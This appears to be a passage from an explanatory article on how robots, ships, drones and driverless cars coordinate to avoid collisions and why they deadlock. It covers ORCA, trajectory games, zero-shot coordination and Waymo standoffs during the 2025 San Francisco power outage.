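| **A moves right at 0.16 m/s** | 1.0 m | 1.4 m | 1.8 m |

If both robots make the full correction, they are on course to pass 1.8 metres apart. At the next update, A's computer calculates that B is moving aside fast enough to leave a metre even if A drives straight, so A straightens. B straightens for the same reason, and they are back on a collision course. They keep swerving and straightening as they approach each other.

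Jur van den Berg and colleagues removed this oscillation by giving each robot half of the correction. Their method is called Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA). Let **u** be the smallest change in **w** that reaches the edge of the cone, and let **n** be the direction pointing straight out of the cone there. A may choose any new velocity **v** that satisfies

(**v** − (**v**A + ½**u**))·**n** ≥ 0,

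and B may choose any that satisfies

(**v** − (**v**B − ½**u**))·(−**n**) ≥ 0.

Each condition permits the velocities on one side of a straight line (a half-plane). Each robot picks the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one. Adding the two conditions shows that the new relative velocity must lie on the edge of the cone or outside it, so the robots cannot collide while they keep to these velocities.

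In the example, **u** is about 0.16 metres per second to A's right. Each robot therefore moves to its own right at half that speed, 0.08 metres per second, and they pass a metre apart. Neither straightens at the next update, because doing so alone would cut the distance to 0.6 metres, as the table shows.

ORCA gives a robot one half-plane of allowed velocities for each neighbour, and the robot needs a velocity that lies in all of them. In a dense crowd, there may be no such velocity. ORCA then picks the velocity that breaks these limits the least, but it can no longer guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions.

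### When one robot does not do its half

If B ignores A and drives straight, A's half of the correction leaves their centres on course to pass 0.6 metres apart, so they would collide. But A recalculates ten times a second. At each update, it detects that B has not moved aside and makes half of the remaining correction. Within half a second, A has made nearly the whole correction itself. It gets past B safely as long as it has enough time and room.

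In *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*, Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an encounter between three robots without enough room. One robot did not try to avoid the others. Another used a version of ORCA adapted to wheeled robots, which cannot slide sideways. It relied on the first robot to help avoid a collision and ended up trapped between its two neighbours.

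Two robots that follow the rule can still clash if they measure the encounter differently. Suppose A's sensors are wrong by 0.3 metres, so that B's path appears to run 0.1 metres to the right of A's instead of 0.2 metres to the left. A now moves left, because that looks like the shortest way to avoid B, while B still moves to its own right. Since they face each other, these are the same direction, and the two half-corrections almost cancel. The robots keep sidestepping together, like two people in a corridor, until A gets a better measurement.

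ORCA also assumes its neighbours will keep their current velocities. Imran and colleagues note that this makes it fast but often short-sighted, and can bring oscillations back. It cannot represent a plan such as slowing down now so that another robot can clear a doorway in four seconds.

### Trajectory games

A trajectory game covers the whole manoeuvre. Each agent chooses a trajectory, meaning its planned positions and speeds over the next several seconds. It tries to minimise its own cost function, which typically counts delay, effort and distance from its goal, but it may not choose a trajectory that collides with another agent's.

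The solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium, a set of trajectories in which no agent can lower its own cost by switching to another trajectory that the others' trajectories leave open to it. It is called "generalised" because the trajectories open to each agent depend on those the others choose, whereas in the ordinary equilibrium of the payoff tables, one player's options never depend on another's choice.

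A small example shows how many solutions there can be. Two robots, A and B, meet exactly head-on and need at least a metre between their paths. A shifts *a* metres and B shifts *b* metres, each to its own right, with negative numbers for shifts to the left. Their costs are *a*² and *b*², and the shared constraint is |*a* + *b*| ≥ 1.

If B shifts half a metre right, A's lowest-cost permitted shift is also half a metre right, at a cost of 0.25. (Shifting 1.5 metres left would have a cost of 2.25.) The same holds for B, so it is an equilibrium for both to shift half a metre right. Every other way of dividing the metre between them, on either side, is also an equilibrium. For example, both could shift half a metre left, or A could shift one metre and B none.

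Suppose A's computer finds the right-hand solution and B's finds the left-hand one. A shifts half a metre to its right, B shifts half a metre to its left, and they stay head-on, even though both computers used the correct cost functions and constraint and each found a correct solution. The robots also stay head-on if each computer finds the equilibrium in which only the other robot moves aside, because then neither does.

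Designers can remove part of this ambiguity by making the interaction a *potential game*, in which a single formula changes by exactly as much as an agent's cost whenever that agent alone changes its plan. Here the formula is *a*² + *b*², which is smallest when the robots divide the metre equally. Its minimum is the same on the left and on the right, so the choice of side remains ambiguous.

The same thing happens in less artificial games. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes a chase in which the two agents plan separately. The pursuer's computer finds an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader's computer finds one in which the evader turns left. An agent can partly remedy this by repeating the calculation several times and keeping more than one solution.

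Many planners would miss a second solution because they start from a guess and improve it in small steps until no small change helps. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) searches more widely and, in its driving and racing examples, finds distinct equilibria that step-by-step solvers often miss. When an overtaking car was given a lower priority and a higher penalty for driving close to others, it first waited for oncoming traffic to clear and eventually gave up overtaking.

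Imran and colleagues' planner first lists the alternative paths, grouped into homotopy classes. Two paths belong to the same class if one can bend into the other without crossing an obstacle, so passing someone on the left and passing on the right are different classes. One example with five agents had 270 combinations of classes. The planner quickly scores the combinations for length, smoothness and crowding, then solves a potential game for each of the best few. A penalty for changing class keeps the robots from switching back and forth.

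The table gives average results for three robots in 100 random simulated encounters.

| Method | Path length | Closest distance | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential game with path classes | 5.81 m | 2.53 m | 16.1 s |
| Potential game without them | 5.65 m | 2.06 m | 17.7 s |
| ORCA for wheeled robots | 5.73 m | 1.95 m | 17.8 s |

The planner's paths were slightly longer, but they left more clearance and took less time to complete. In a trial with two real robots and an unpredictable pedestrian, the planner found a way round the person, while the solver crashed in the version without path classes. A single central computer planned for both robots in the hardware trials, so these trials did not test whether two separate computers would choose the same combination of paths. Computing time also rises steeply with the number of agents, from about 44 milliseconds per update with three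 to about 1.3 seconds with six.

### Inferring which solution others are following

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, have a robot watch what others do and work out which equilibrium they are heading for. Their main example is a robot crossing an open space with two people, all three simulated. Its planner works as follows:

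1. It solves the game from 50 random starting guesses, which produces a collection of equilibria.
2. For each equilibrium, it predicts where the people will be a tenth of a second later.
3. It compares the predictions with what happens, and gives more weight to the equilibria that predicted well.
4. It merges solutions that have become the same, and follows its own part in the one with the most weight.

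Suppose two equilibria are equally likely at first. One predicts that a person will move 10 centimetres to the right and the other 10 centimetres to the left, and people typically stray from a prediction by about 10 centimetres. The person moves 5 centimetres right. If these errors follow a bell curve, the probability of the right-hand equilibrium rises to 73%. After three such observations, it reaches 95% if the errors are independent.

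With two agents, Peters and colleagues found two kinds of equilibrium, depending on which agent went first. That agent met its objective slightly better, so neither equilibrium was better for both. With three agents, they found eight kinds. In six, the agents crossed one after another, with one equilibrium for each possible order. In the other two, the agents circled round each other, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and every agent met its objective best.

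Across 100 simulations with three agents, a robot that inferred the equilibrium did better on its own objective than one that picked an equilibrium at random and stuck to it. The people also did better on theirs. The method ran at close to real time with three agents, but with five, an average planning step took 3.2 seconds, which is too slow for most encounters.

The simulated people reached an equilibrium among themselves before the robot joined, and the robot had to adapt to it. This is a reasonable way to treat pedestrians, who read each other better than a robot can. It is less clear what happens when two such robots meet and each waits for the other to choose first.

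### Making the choice during the encounter

Varga (2017), in *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour*, gives the example of two driverless cars meeting on a road that parked cars have narrowed to one lane. Game theory's standard answer for identical agents is to choose at random, but Varga argues that random choices should not control cars in such a place.

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way for identical cars to take different roles. Each car keeps every acceptable outcome open and stores a number, its "opinion", which might be positive for going first and negative for waiting. It estimates the other car's opinion from how that car is moving and shifts its own in the opposite direction.

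A simplified version shows why the cars end up in different roles. Let *x* and *y* be the two opinions, and suppose they change at the rates

*k*(*x* − *y*) − *dx* for the first car and *k*(*y* − *x*) − *dy* for the second,

where *k* is how strongly each responds to the difference and *d* is how quickly an opinion fades. Subtracting one from the other, the difference *x* − *y* changes at (2*k* − *d*) times its own size. If *k* is more than half of *d*, any difference grows, however small it was. The full model also limits the opinions, so they settle at one positive and one negative value. Two exactly equal opinions would stay equal, but in practice noise and small differences in position will separate them.

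Qi and colleagues tested this on two simulated cars that had to swap places in a narrow corridor with a side pocket. Some cars always played their part in outcome A, in which the first car gives way, and others in outcome B, in which the second car does. A third type followed the rule that the car closer to the narrow part goes first. The table shows how often each pairing succeeded in 100 runs.

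| First car | Second car: always A | Second car: always B | Second car: closer goes first | Second car: adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 100% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| **Always B** | 0% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| **Closer goes first** | 48% | 51% | 76% | 100% |
| **Adapts** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The priority rule failed in almost a quarter of the encounters where both cars used it. These failures happened when the cars were about equally close, so that noise and delay made them disagree about which had priority. The adaptive cars can also briefly misread each other, but the difference between their opinions grows and soon leads them to take compatible roles.

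In another simulation, two robot arms sorted cubes across a shared table. They finished the task in all 20 trials with the adaptive method, in 11 when one arm always had priority, and in 3 with no coordination.

These results depend on conditions that will not always hold. The other agent must be willing to take part in one of the acceptable outcomes, and in the corridor each car knew the other's destination. The method handles only two agents and two options at a time. Qi and colleagues ran ten cars in a simulated neighbourhood without a collision, but they assumed that no car met more than one other at once. The method can also be unfair, because a car that adapts to everyone will always give way to a car that never does, which a manufacturer could exploit.

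### Ships that divide the work between them

ORCA's equal split of the avoidance effort makes sense for identical robots but not for a loaded tanker and a small ferry. *A collaborative collision avoidance strategy for autonomous ships under mixed scenarios* therefore calculates a separate share for each ship. It treats the division as a cooperative game, in which agents can make binding agreements about how to divide the burden or the gains.

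The division has to meet two conditions. *Group rationality* means that the ships achieve everything they could as a group. *Individual rationality* means that no ship does worse by cooperating than it would alone. The ships then use a generalised form of reciprocal velocity obstacles, in which the shares can be unequal. In the published case studies, all the ships passed clear of each other.

When agents split the work of avoiding a collision, their shares must add up to the full clearance needed. Suppose a tanker and a ferry need another 1,000 metres of clearance, with the tanker providing 20% and the ferry 80%. If the ferry's computer uses a different formula and assigns the ferry only 60%, the ships end up 200 metres short.

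In *Distributed coordination for collision avoidance of multiple ships considering ship maneuverability* (Li, Liu and Negenborn, 2019), ships agree on their manoeuvres with each other. Each ship predicts where it would go with each of seven rudder angles, from 30° to port to 30° to starboard. The prediction uses a model of how that ship turns, because a plan that assumes an instant turn would leave less room than expected. The ships then exchange messages to find the combination of rudder angles and steering times that avoids every collision in the least total time. Four ships have 2,401 combinations of angles alone, so the ships use algorithms that divide the search among them.

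Crewed ships may not join such an exchange. In *Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vessels in a Mixed Traffic Environment*, Verma and Samvedi (2024) simulated four autonomous and four crewed ships in three parallel lanes. The autonomous ships form a coalition, and when two of them are in conflict, they choose the pair of actions with the greatest total safety, as long as neither is worse off than it would be without cooperating. In a conflict with a crewed ship, an autonomous ship chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

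At one point, two autonomous ships both planned to move into the middle lane, so one waited for the other to move and then followed. Cooperating ships kept larger distances and had lower peak risks than ships that each acted for their own safety, at starting speeds from 8 to 18 knots. The advantage shrank when one crewed ship went faster and kept a shorter distance than the other crewed ships.

The simulated crews never changed path, so the worst case was fairly mild. Some real crews would turn to starboard just as an autonomous ship moved into the water they were turning towards.

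### Keeping drones on the same timetable

If a planner has already given each drone (unmanned aerial vehicle, or UAV) a safe route, the drones may only need to agree on timing. In *Game-Theoretic Coordination for Time-Critical Missions of UAV Systems*, Aramyan, Manucharyan and colleagues (2025) treat this as a game over each drone's *virtual time*, the point it has reached in its planned flight. A drone flies at its planned pace when its virtual time runs at a rate of 1, and 20% faster at a rate of 1.2. When all the virtual times match, the drones will arrive together.

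Each drone adjusts its own rate to minimise

*w*₁(rate − 1)² + *w*₂ × (average squared gap from neighbours) + *w*₃(acceleration of virtual time)²,

added up over the future, with later moments counting for less. The three terms penalise leaving the planned pace, being out of step with others and changing speed sharply. For example, if one drone is 2 seconds ahead of another, it could slow to 0.8 while the other speeds up to 1.2, and they would be level after 5 seconds.

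Unlike the robots choosing between left and right, these drones have only one equilibrium. Whenever their clocks differ, the drones adjust them towards each other. Aramyan and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique and that the differences shrink exponentially. Their proof assumes that every drone can communicate with every other and follows its route perfectly.

They then simulated six drones, which began between 0 and 4 seconds ahead of schedule, under less favourable conditions.

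| Conditions | Time until the drones were in step |
|---|---|
| All drones linked, no wind | 4.15 s |
| Links only between drones close together, no wind | about 11 s |
| Each link has a 70% chance of working, with wind | 17.25 s |

In the middle case, two drones relayed messages between others that were out of range of each other. The last case changed both the links and the wind, which started at 7 metres per second and died away after 18 seconds, just after the drones synchronised. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of lost messages from that of being blown off course.

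In another simulation, six drones flew routes that all crossed at one point. When two came close, they stopped trying to match clocks and changed speed to stay apart, then matched clocks again afterwards. The drones stayed at least half a metre apart. The researchers had given each drone a different avoidance distance and a different weight on keeping clear, so the drones did not all react alike. These differences served as a tie-breaking rule, which the researchers had to set before the flight.

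### Learning with partners and meeting strangers

The methods so far rely on engineers to write down a rule or a cost. Agents can instead learn by trial and error. Researchers usually describe the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world, such as the positions of two robots near a doorway
- a set of actions for each agent
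- the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions
- an observation for each agent, which may show it only part of the state
- a reward that all the agents share.

An agent's *policy* is how it chooses actions from what it has seen and done so far. The aim is to find policies that together earn the largest expected reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. "Decentralised" means each agent acts on its own observations, so a robot approaching a blind corner cannot base its decision on what the robot round the corner can see.

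The most common way to train such agents is self-play, in which they practise only with each other and can develop private conventions. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that use the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". The convention raises their score, but a new partner would think the hint was about colour.

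Agents trained separately can learn incompatible conventions, even in a tiny game. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) trained agents 30 times on a very small version of Hanabi, changing only the random starting point. Agents from runs that had learned different conventions miscoordinated when they played together. Cars trained separately by two companies could have the same trouble at a junction, even if each company's cars coordinated well with one another.

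Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, change how agents are trained to improve zero-shot coordination, which means working with a new partner at the first meeting, without practice. In their main example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

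Consider a game in which two agents are rewarded only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and one gives 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine, but nothing distinguishes those levers from each other, so another pair will probably settle on a different one. When agents from separate pairs play together, they match one time in nine on average, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do far better by choosing the 0.9 lever, which both can pick out because it is the only one with that reward.

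Other-play finds that lever by relabelling the game at random during training. It uses the game's symmetries, which are the ways of swapping labels that leave everything else unchanged. The agent looks for the policy *π* with the highest average of

*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)),

where *J* is the expected reward, *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two partners' parts of the policy, and *φ* is a random symmetry applied to the second part. If the agent relies on one of the nine equal levers, the relabelled partner pulls it only a ninth of the time. No relabelling changes the odd lever. Other-play would choose it even if it paid 0.12.

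Other-play would not help two ships meeting head-on choose which way to turn, because left and right are mirror images. If the ships can only turn, they do no better than the captains who tossed coins, with an average penalty of 50 each. If they can also slow to a crawl and edge past each other for a penalty of 5, other-play would teach both to slow down, because that penalty stays the same when left and right are swapped. A rule that both turn right would avoid any penalty, but someone outside the training has to supply it.

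Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with other-play scored higher in full Hanabi with independently trained partners than self-play agents did. In preliminary tests, the other-play agents also scored higher with people. However, the method requires a list of the game's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find.

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the list. Its method starts with an agent that acts at random. A second agent is trained to play well with the first, a third to play well with the second, and so on, with all the trained agents learning at the same time. The random agent's hints have no hidden meaning, so the second agent can learn only what they literally convey. In Hanabi, the results were competitive with those of other methods, including when the agents were paired with a program that imitates human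 play.

This does not replace other-play everywhere. In the lever game, a partner who pulls levers at random makes each of the nine good levers worth 0.1 on average and the odd one worth 0.09. The second agent therefore picks one of the nine, and the later agents follow it. Strangers then match only once in nine meetings again.

Training has still not solved the problem of unfamiliar partners. Qi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that agents whose joint behaviour is fixed during training are not flexible enough to deal with agents designed or trained differently. Hu and colleagues asked the easier question of which learning method independent designers should agree on, and other-play is a good answer if they all use it.

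### What the agents have to share

| Family | What the agents must share | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity obstacles with ORCA | a rule for dividing the avoidance | one robot has to do it all, or gets trapped |
| Trajectory games | a model of each other's costs, and a choice of equilibrium | two correct plans can collide |
| Cooperative and timing games | a channel, and a formula for dividing the work | outsiders become obstacles, and agreement slows or fails |
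| Learning | a training method, or training together | private conventions clash |

A rule is the easiest of these to share among strangers. A regulator can publish ORCA's two half-plane conditions on one page, and a manufacturer can test a robot against them without seeing its software. A cost model is harder to check, because nobody can observe how much another driver minds a delay. A communication channel needs compatible equipment on both sides, so it can't be used in many encounters with small boats or pedestrians. Shared training requires competitors to coordinate before their products meet.

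With the methods of Peters and of Qi, agents need to share less in advance because they infer the rest by watching each other. This works only if an agent's motion reveals its choice while the others still have time to respond. A small robot reveals its choice almost at once, but a large ship may take a minute to begin turning visibly. The ship would do better to announce its intent or follow a fixed rule, and watch other ships to check that they do what they should.

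## Why do agents that avoid collisions get stuck?

A robot or car with no safe path can usually stop, which is harder for a loaded tanker and impossible for an airliner in flight. Stopping avoids a collision, but the stopped robot or car becomes an obstacle. Others may then have no safe path either, and stop too.

### Deadlock and livelock

Suppose two cars meet on a street that parked cars have narrowed to one lane. Each stops and waits for the other to back out. In 1971 the computer scientist Edward Coffman and colleagues described four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock like this to occur. They were writing about programs that compete for a computer's memory and devices, but the conditions also apply to the two cars.

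| Condition | On the narrow street | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | each stretch has room for only one car | a wider street |
| Hold and wait | each car keeps its stretch while it waits for the next | entering only when the whole street is free |
| No pre-emption | nobody can make a car give up its stretch | a rule or a person that makes one car reverse |
| Circular wait | A waits for B's stretch, and B waits for A's | one-way traffic |

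The circle can include more than two agents, as with the three ships that each had to give way to the next. In the crossing game, both agents waited in 96% of encounters. Neither had entered the crossing, so either could have ended the standstill by going. On the narrow street, neither car can get through by going forward, so one has to back up.

Now suppose both cars are programmed to reverse 10 metres when they meet another car, then drive on once the road ahead looks clear. Both reverse, detect a clear road, and drive back to where they met. Computer scientists call this livelock, in which agents keep moving but make no progress. To detect it, a program needs to check whether the car is closer to its destination than it was a minute ago, not just whether it has stopped.

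### The freezing robot

A single robot can also get stuck among people who are moving freely. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every forward path as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a workable path usually exists.

One apparent cause is uncertainty about where people will move. Suppose a planner allows for each pedestrian's velocity to differ from its estimate by up to half a metre per second in any direction. Five seconds ahead, each pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle of about 20 square metres, and a few such circles fill a room. Engineers therefore tried to predict each person's movements more precisely or limited how much uncertainty the planner considered.

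Trautman and Krause argued that this doesn't address the main cause, because a robot can freeze even when it predicts every individual path perfectly. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder. Suppose four people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast down a 3-metre corridor, with gaps of 20 centimetres between them and beside the walls. A robot 40 centimetres wide finds no way through if it assumes they will keep to their paths. But if the two on the left and the two on the right each moved 15 centimetres outwards, a half-metre gap would open in the middle. People get through crowds because they make room for each other.

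The planner that Trautman and Krause developed predicts the robot and the people together:

1. It gives each agent, including the robot, a probability distribution over possible paths.
2. For every combination of paths, it multiplies the probability by a factor for each pair of agents at each moment. The factor is 1 − *α* exp(−*d*/2*h*²), where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin and *α* sets how strongly the margin counts.
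3. It finds the most likely combination, and the robot takes the first step of its own path.
4. It measures everyone's position again and repeats the calculation.

With *α* = 1, *h* = 0.5 and distances in metres, the factor is 0 if two agents would be in the same place, 0.39 if they would be 25 centimetres apart and 0.98 if they would be 2 metres apart. The factor nearly rules out combinations in which the robot walks into someone, but still allows those in which people step aside for it.

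*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* tested the approach in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with 488 runs in which a robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. At densities near one person per square metre, a version that also considered several possible destinations for each person did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that did not expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way.

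An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot for safety, which probably influenced the crowd. Diners hardly noticed the robot at first, and people can make room only for a robot they have seen, so the researchers gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

Later methods reduce freezing in other ways. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from areas where it might freeze, but cannot prevent freezing altogether unless people cooperate. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has robots follow groups of people already going in a suitable direction, which reduced freezing in tests with recorded and simulated crowds.

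If two robots meet and each assumes the other will not make room, both can freeze, causing a deadlock. If each assumes the other will make all the room, neither moves aside and they may collide. An agent's model of how others cooperate therefore has to match what they will actually do.

### Standoffs in San Francisco and Austin

On 6 December 2025, three driverless Waymo taxis blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two of them made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn, according to the company's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The third was coming downhill and could not get past. It appeared to have stopped when it sensed the others, according to KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025).

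A resident who had just pulled out of his garage was stuck behind them. SFist (2025) reported that one car played a message that it could not move but that help was on the way. In a second video described in Futurism's *Bumper to Bumper*, a man who appears to be a Waymo employee gets into one car and backs it up. The other car then starts to drive away, but stops again. Waymo said its roadside team had driven the vehicles back to the depot, according to *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (Friedman, 2025).

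Sharing an operator was therefore not enough to prevent the standoff or resolve it remotely. Waymo did not say in its statements why the cars stayed where they were. They may have been stopped deliberately, since a car that has just touched another could do more damage by moving. In that case, a rule about which car should reverse would not have helped, because neither car should have moved until someone had checked it.

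In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a standoff between robotaxis from three companies: a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a Zoox. Herger (2026) published the video in *First Robotaxi Triell*. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), places the scene on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. It cites the person filming, who said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed and advanced without clearing the way.

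If that description is right, the Cybercab's movements resemble livelock. According to the Chinese item, the cars got stuck because the companies' separate software cannot negotiate across brands. That is plausible, but a video of three cars cannot show what their programs were doing, and neither account quotes any of the companies.

A second Austin standoff followed within about a week. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports photographs and posts from a Cybercab passenger, who wrote that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped in front of the Cybercab just as another Waymo came up behind. The Cybercab could not back up unless the Waymo behind it did so first, so a rule telling it to reverse would have failed unless the rule also applied to that Waymo.

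### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, two weeks after the San Francisco standoff, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The remote operator advises the car without taking control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog developed, and some cars waited where they were.

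Waymo recorded nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during the power outage, according to a report on a city hearing, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

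Such a system can quickly become overloaded. As a simplified example, suppose 70 operators take 30 seconds to answer each request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each ask about once every ten minutes, the operators receive about 80 requests a minute and can keep up. Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask after every two minutes of driving. The operators can still answer only 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 5.7 minutes, with two minutes spent driving and 3.7 waiting.

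The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the power cut that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that operators may need to free particular cars first. If the car at the front of a lane is last in the queue for help, answering the five cars behind it won't free them. Dresner and Stone's junction computer had a similar fault until they gave the front car priority.

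In March 2026, Waymo's attorney Allison Drutchas told a forum held by the US road safety regulator that the usual safety check was counterproductive during the failure, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*. Drutchas said that when so much caution is no longer appropriate, a car should "trust its opinion and proceed", even if nobody has answered its request. It would still treat the junction as a four-way stop and yield to other traffic. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the city hearing that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars no longer need to request a check at each dark light.

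These changes address the cause better than hiring more operators would. It is reasonable for a car to request confirmation when one traffic light fails, but during a power cut hundreds of cars send the same request at once. A single message about the power cut can answer all of these requests. It does not help a car that needs confirmation for another reason, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

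### Who should reverse?

For two cars on a narrow street, the simplest remedy is a tie-breaking rule. On narrow slopes, California's vehicle code requires the driver going downhill to yield, and to back up if necessary. Both drivers can see which of them is going downhill, but the rule doesn't apply when they meet on level ground.

A rule could instead give priority to the car that would have to reverse further. If there is a passing place 10 metres behind A and another 40 metres behind B, A could clear the way in 10 seconds at 1 metre per second, whereas B would need 40. But A may not be able to see the space behind B or how many cars are waiting there. Reversing is also risky, particularly if a cyclist has stopped behind the car.

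Without a rule, the cars can break the tie at random. In each round, each car could independently toss a coin to decide whether to reverse or stay put. There is a 50% chance that exactly one reverses, so they need two rounds on average, or half a minute if each round takes 15 seconds. About 3% of pairs are still stuck after five rounds. The cars could also wait for random lengths of time before trying to move, so that one usually starts first and the other can respond.

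Varga objected to letting random choices control cars on a narrowed road. The objection is weaker for cars that have already stopped, since no result of a coin toss sends them towards each other. But if another car has closed up behind one of them, that one has no room to reverse, whatever the result of the toss.

Messages between fleets would let cars compare how far each would have to back up and how many vehicles are behind it. In the second Austin standoff, the two companies could have arranged for the rear Waymo to reverse first, then the Cybercab. Competing companies would have to agree on a message format and on how cars should act on the information. They would also need a way to check the information, because a car that exaggerated the distance to its nearest passing place would never have to reverse. In the San Francisco standoff, Waymo could have given its own cars any information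 they needed, but it still had to send someone.

People can handle situations that no rule covers, but they are slow and sometimes wrong. When police activity trapped several Zoox taxis in Las Vegas, freeing them took about 10 minutes even with remote help, a company official told the same forum. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo that it could pass a school bus, according to preliminary NTSB findings reported by The Texas Tribune.

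### Planning for every vehicle together

A central planner can avoid some standoffs by choosing every agent's route before any of them move. Computer scientists call this task multi-agent path finding. They represent the map as positions joined by links and divide time into steps. In each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring position or waits. Two agents cannot occupy the same position at once or swap places along a link. The planner looks for routes that get all the agents to their destinations, usually in the least total time.

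Suppose robots A and B must swap ends of a warehouse aisle that is five positions long and closed at both ends, with a recess beside position 3. If the planner fixes A's shortest route first, A reaches position 3 at step 2. B cannot get into the recess before then, so no route remains for it. Planning B first fails in the same way. But a planner that considers both together can find this solution:

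| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 3 | recess | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **B** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Planning for all the robots together takes much more computation than planning for each one separately. On a grid, each robot can wait or move in one of four directions, which gives it up to five options per step. Ten robots can have nearly 10 million combinations for a single step, and twenty can have about 95 trillion.

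Good algorithms avoid listing all the combinations. Conflict-based search first plans each agent's route separately and looks for a clash. It then creates two versions of the plan, each barring a different one of the two agents from that place at that time, and continues with the version that has the shortest total travel time. This is fast when there are few clashes, but each clash can double the number of versions, so 20 could produce about a million.

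Finding a workable plan is easier than finding the quickest one. Daniel Kornhauser, Gary Miller and Paul Spirakis showed in 1984 that a computer can find a workable plan, or establish that none exists, in time that grows only moderately with the size of the map. Jingjin Yu and Steven LaValle proved in 2013 that finding the quickest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. One-way links prevent head-on meetings, but Bernhard Nebel proved in 2020 that on maps with such links, even deciding whether a workable plan exists is NP-hard in general.

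A warehouse can accept a plan slightly slower than the best one, so the computation is often manageable. Public streets are harder because no planner controls every company's cars, let alone delivery vans and pedestrians. Even in a warehouse, a robot that breaks down in an aisle can invalidate many of the other robots' routes. If robots may move only with the planner's permission, they all stop when the planner fails or becomes overloaded.

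### Is standing still safe?

There is a good case for stopping when in doubt, because it gives people time to intervene and a stationary car is unlikely to injure anyone directly. According to Waymo figures cited by Alvarez, its cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. Blocked traffic is often only a nuisance, and sometimes a person can clear it quickly. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, and officials said the delay did not significantly affect the response.

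The San Francisco power cut had worse consequences. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

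Waymo told the state regulator that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's figures are consistent with that, but a single 40-minute delay can lead to a death. Crash statistics would not include such a death, so they cannot show that stopping was safer.

Smith argues that the industry's definition of a safe stopping state should set a minimum standard. Engineers classify a car as level 4 if it can handle every situation within its permitted area without a human driver, and as level 3 if it may need a person to take over. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, while it waits for advice.

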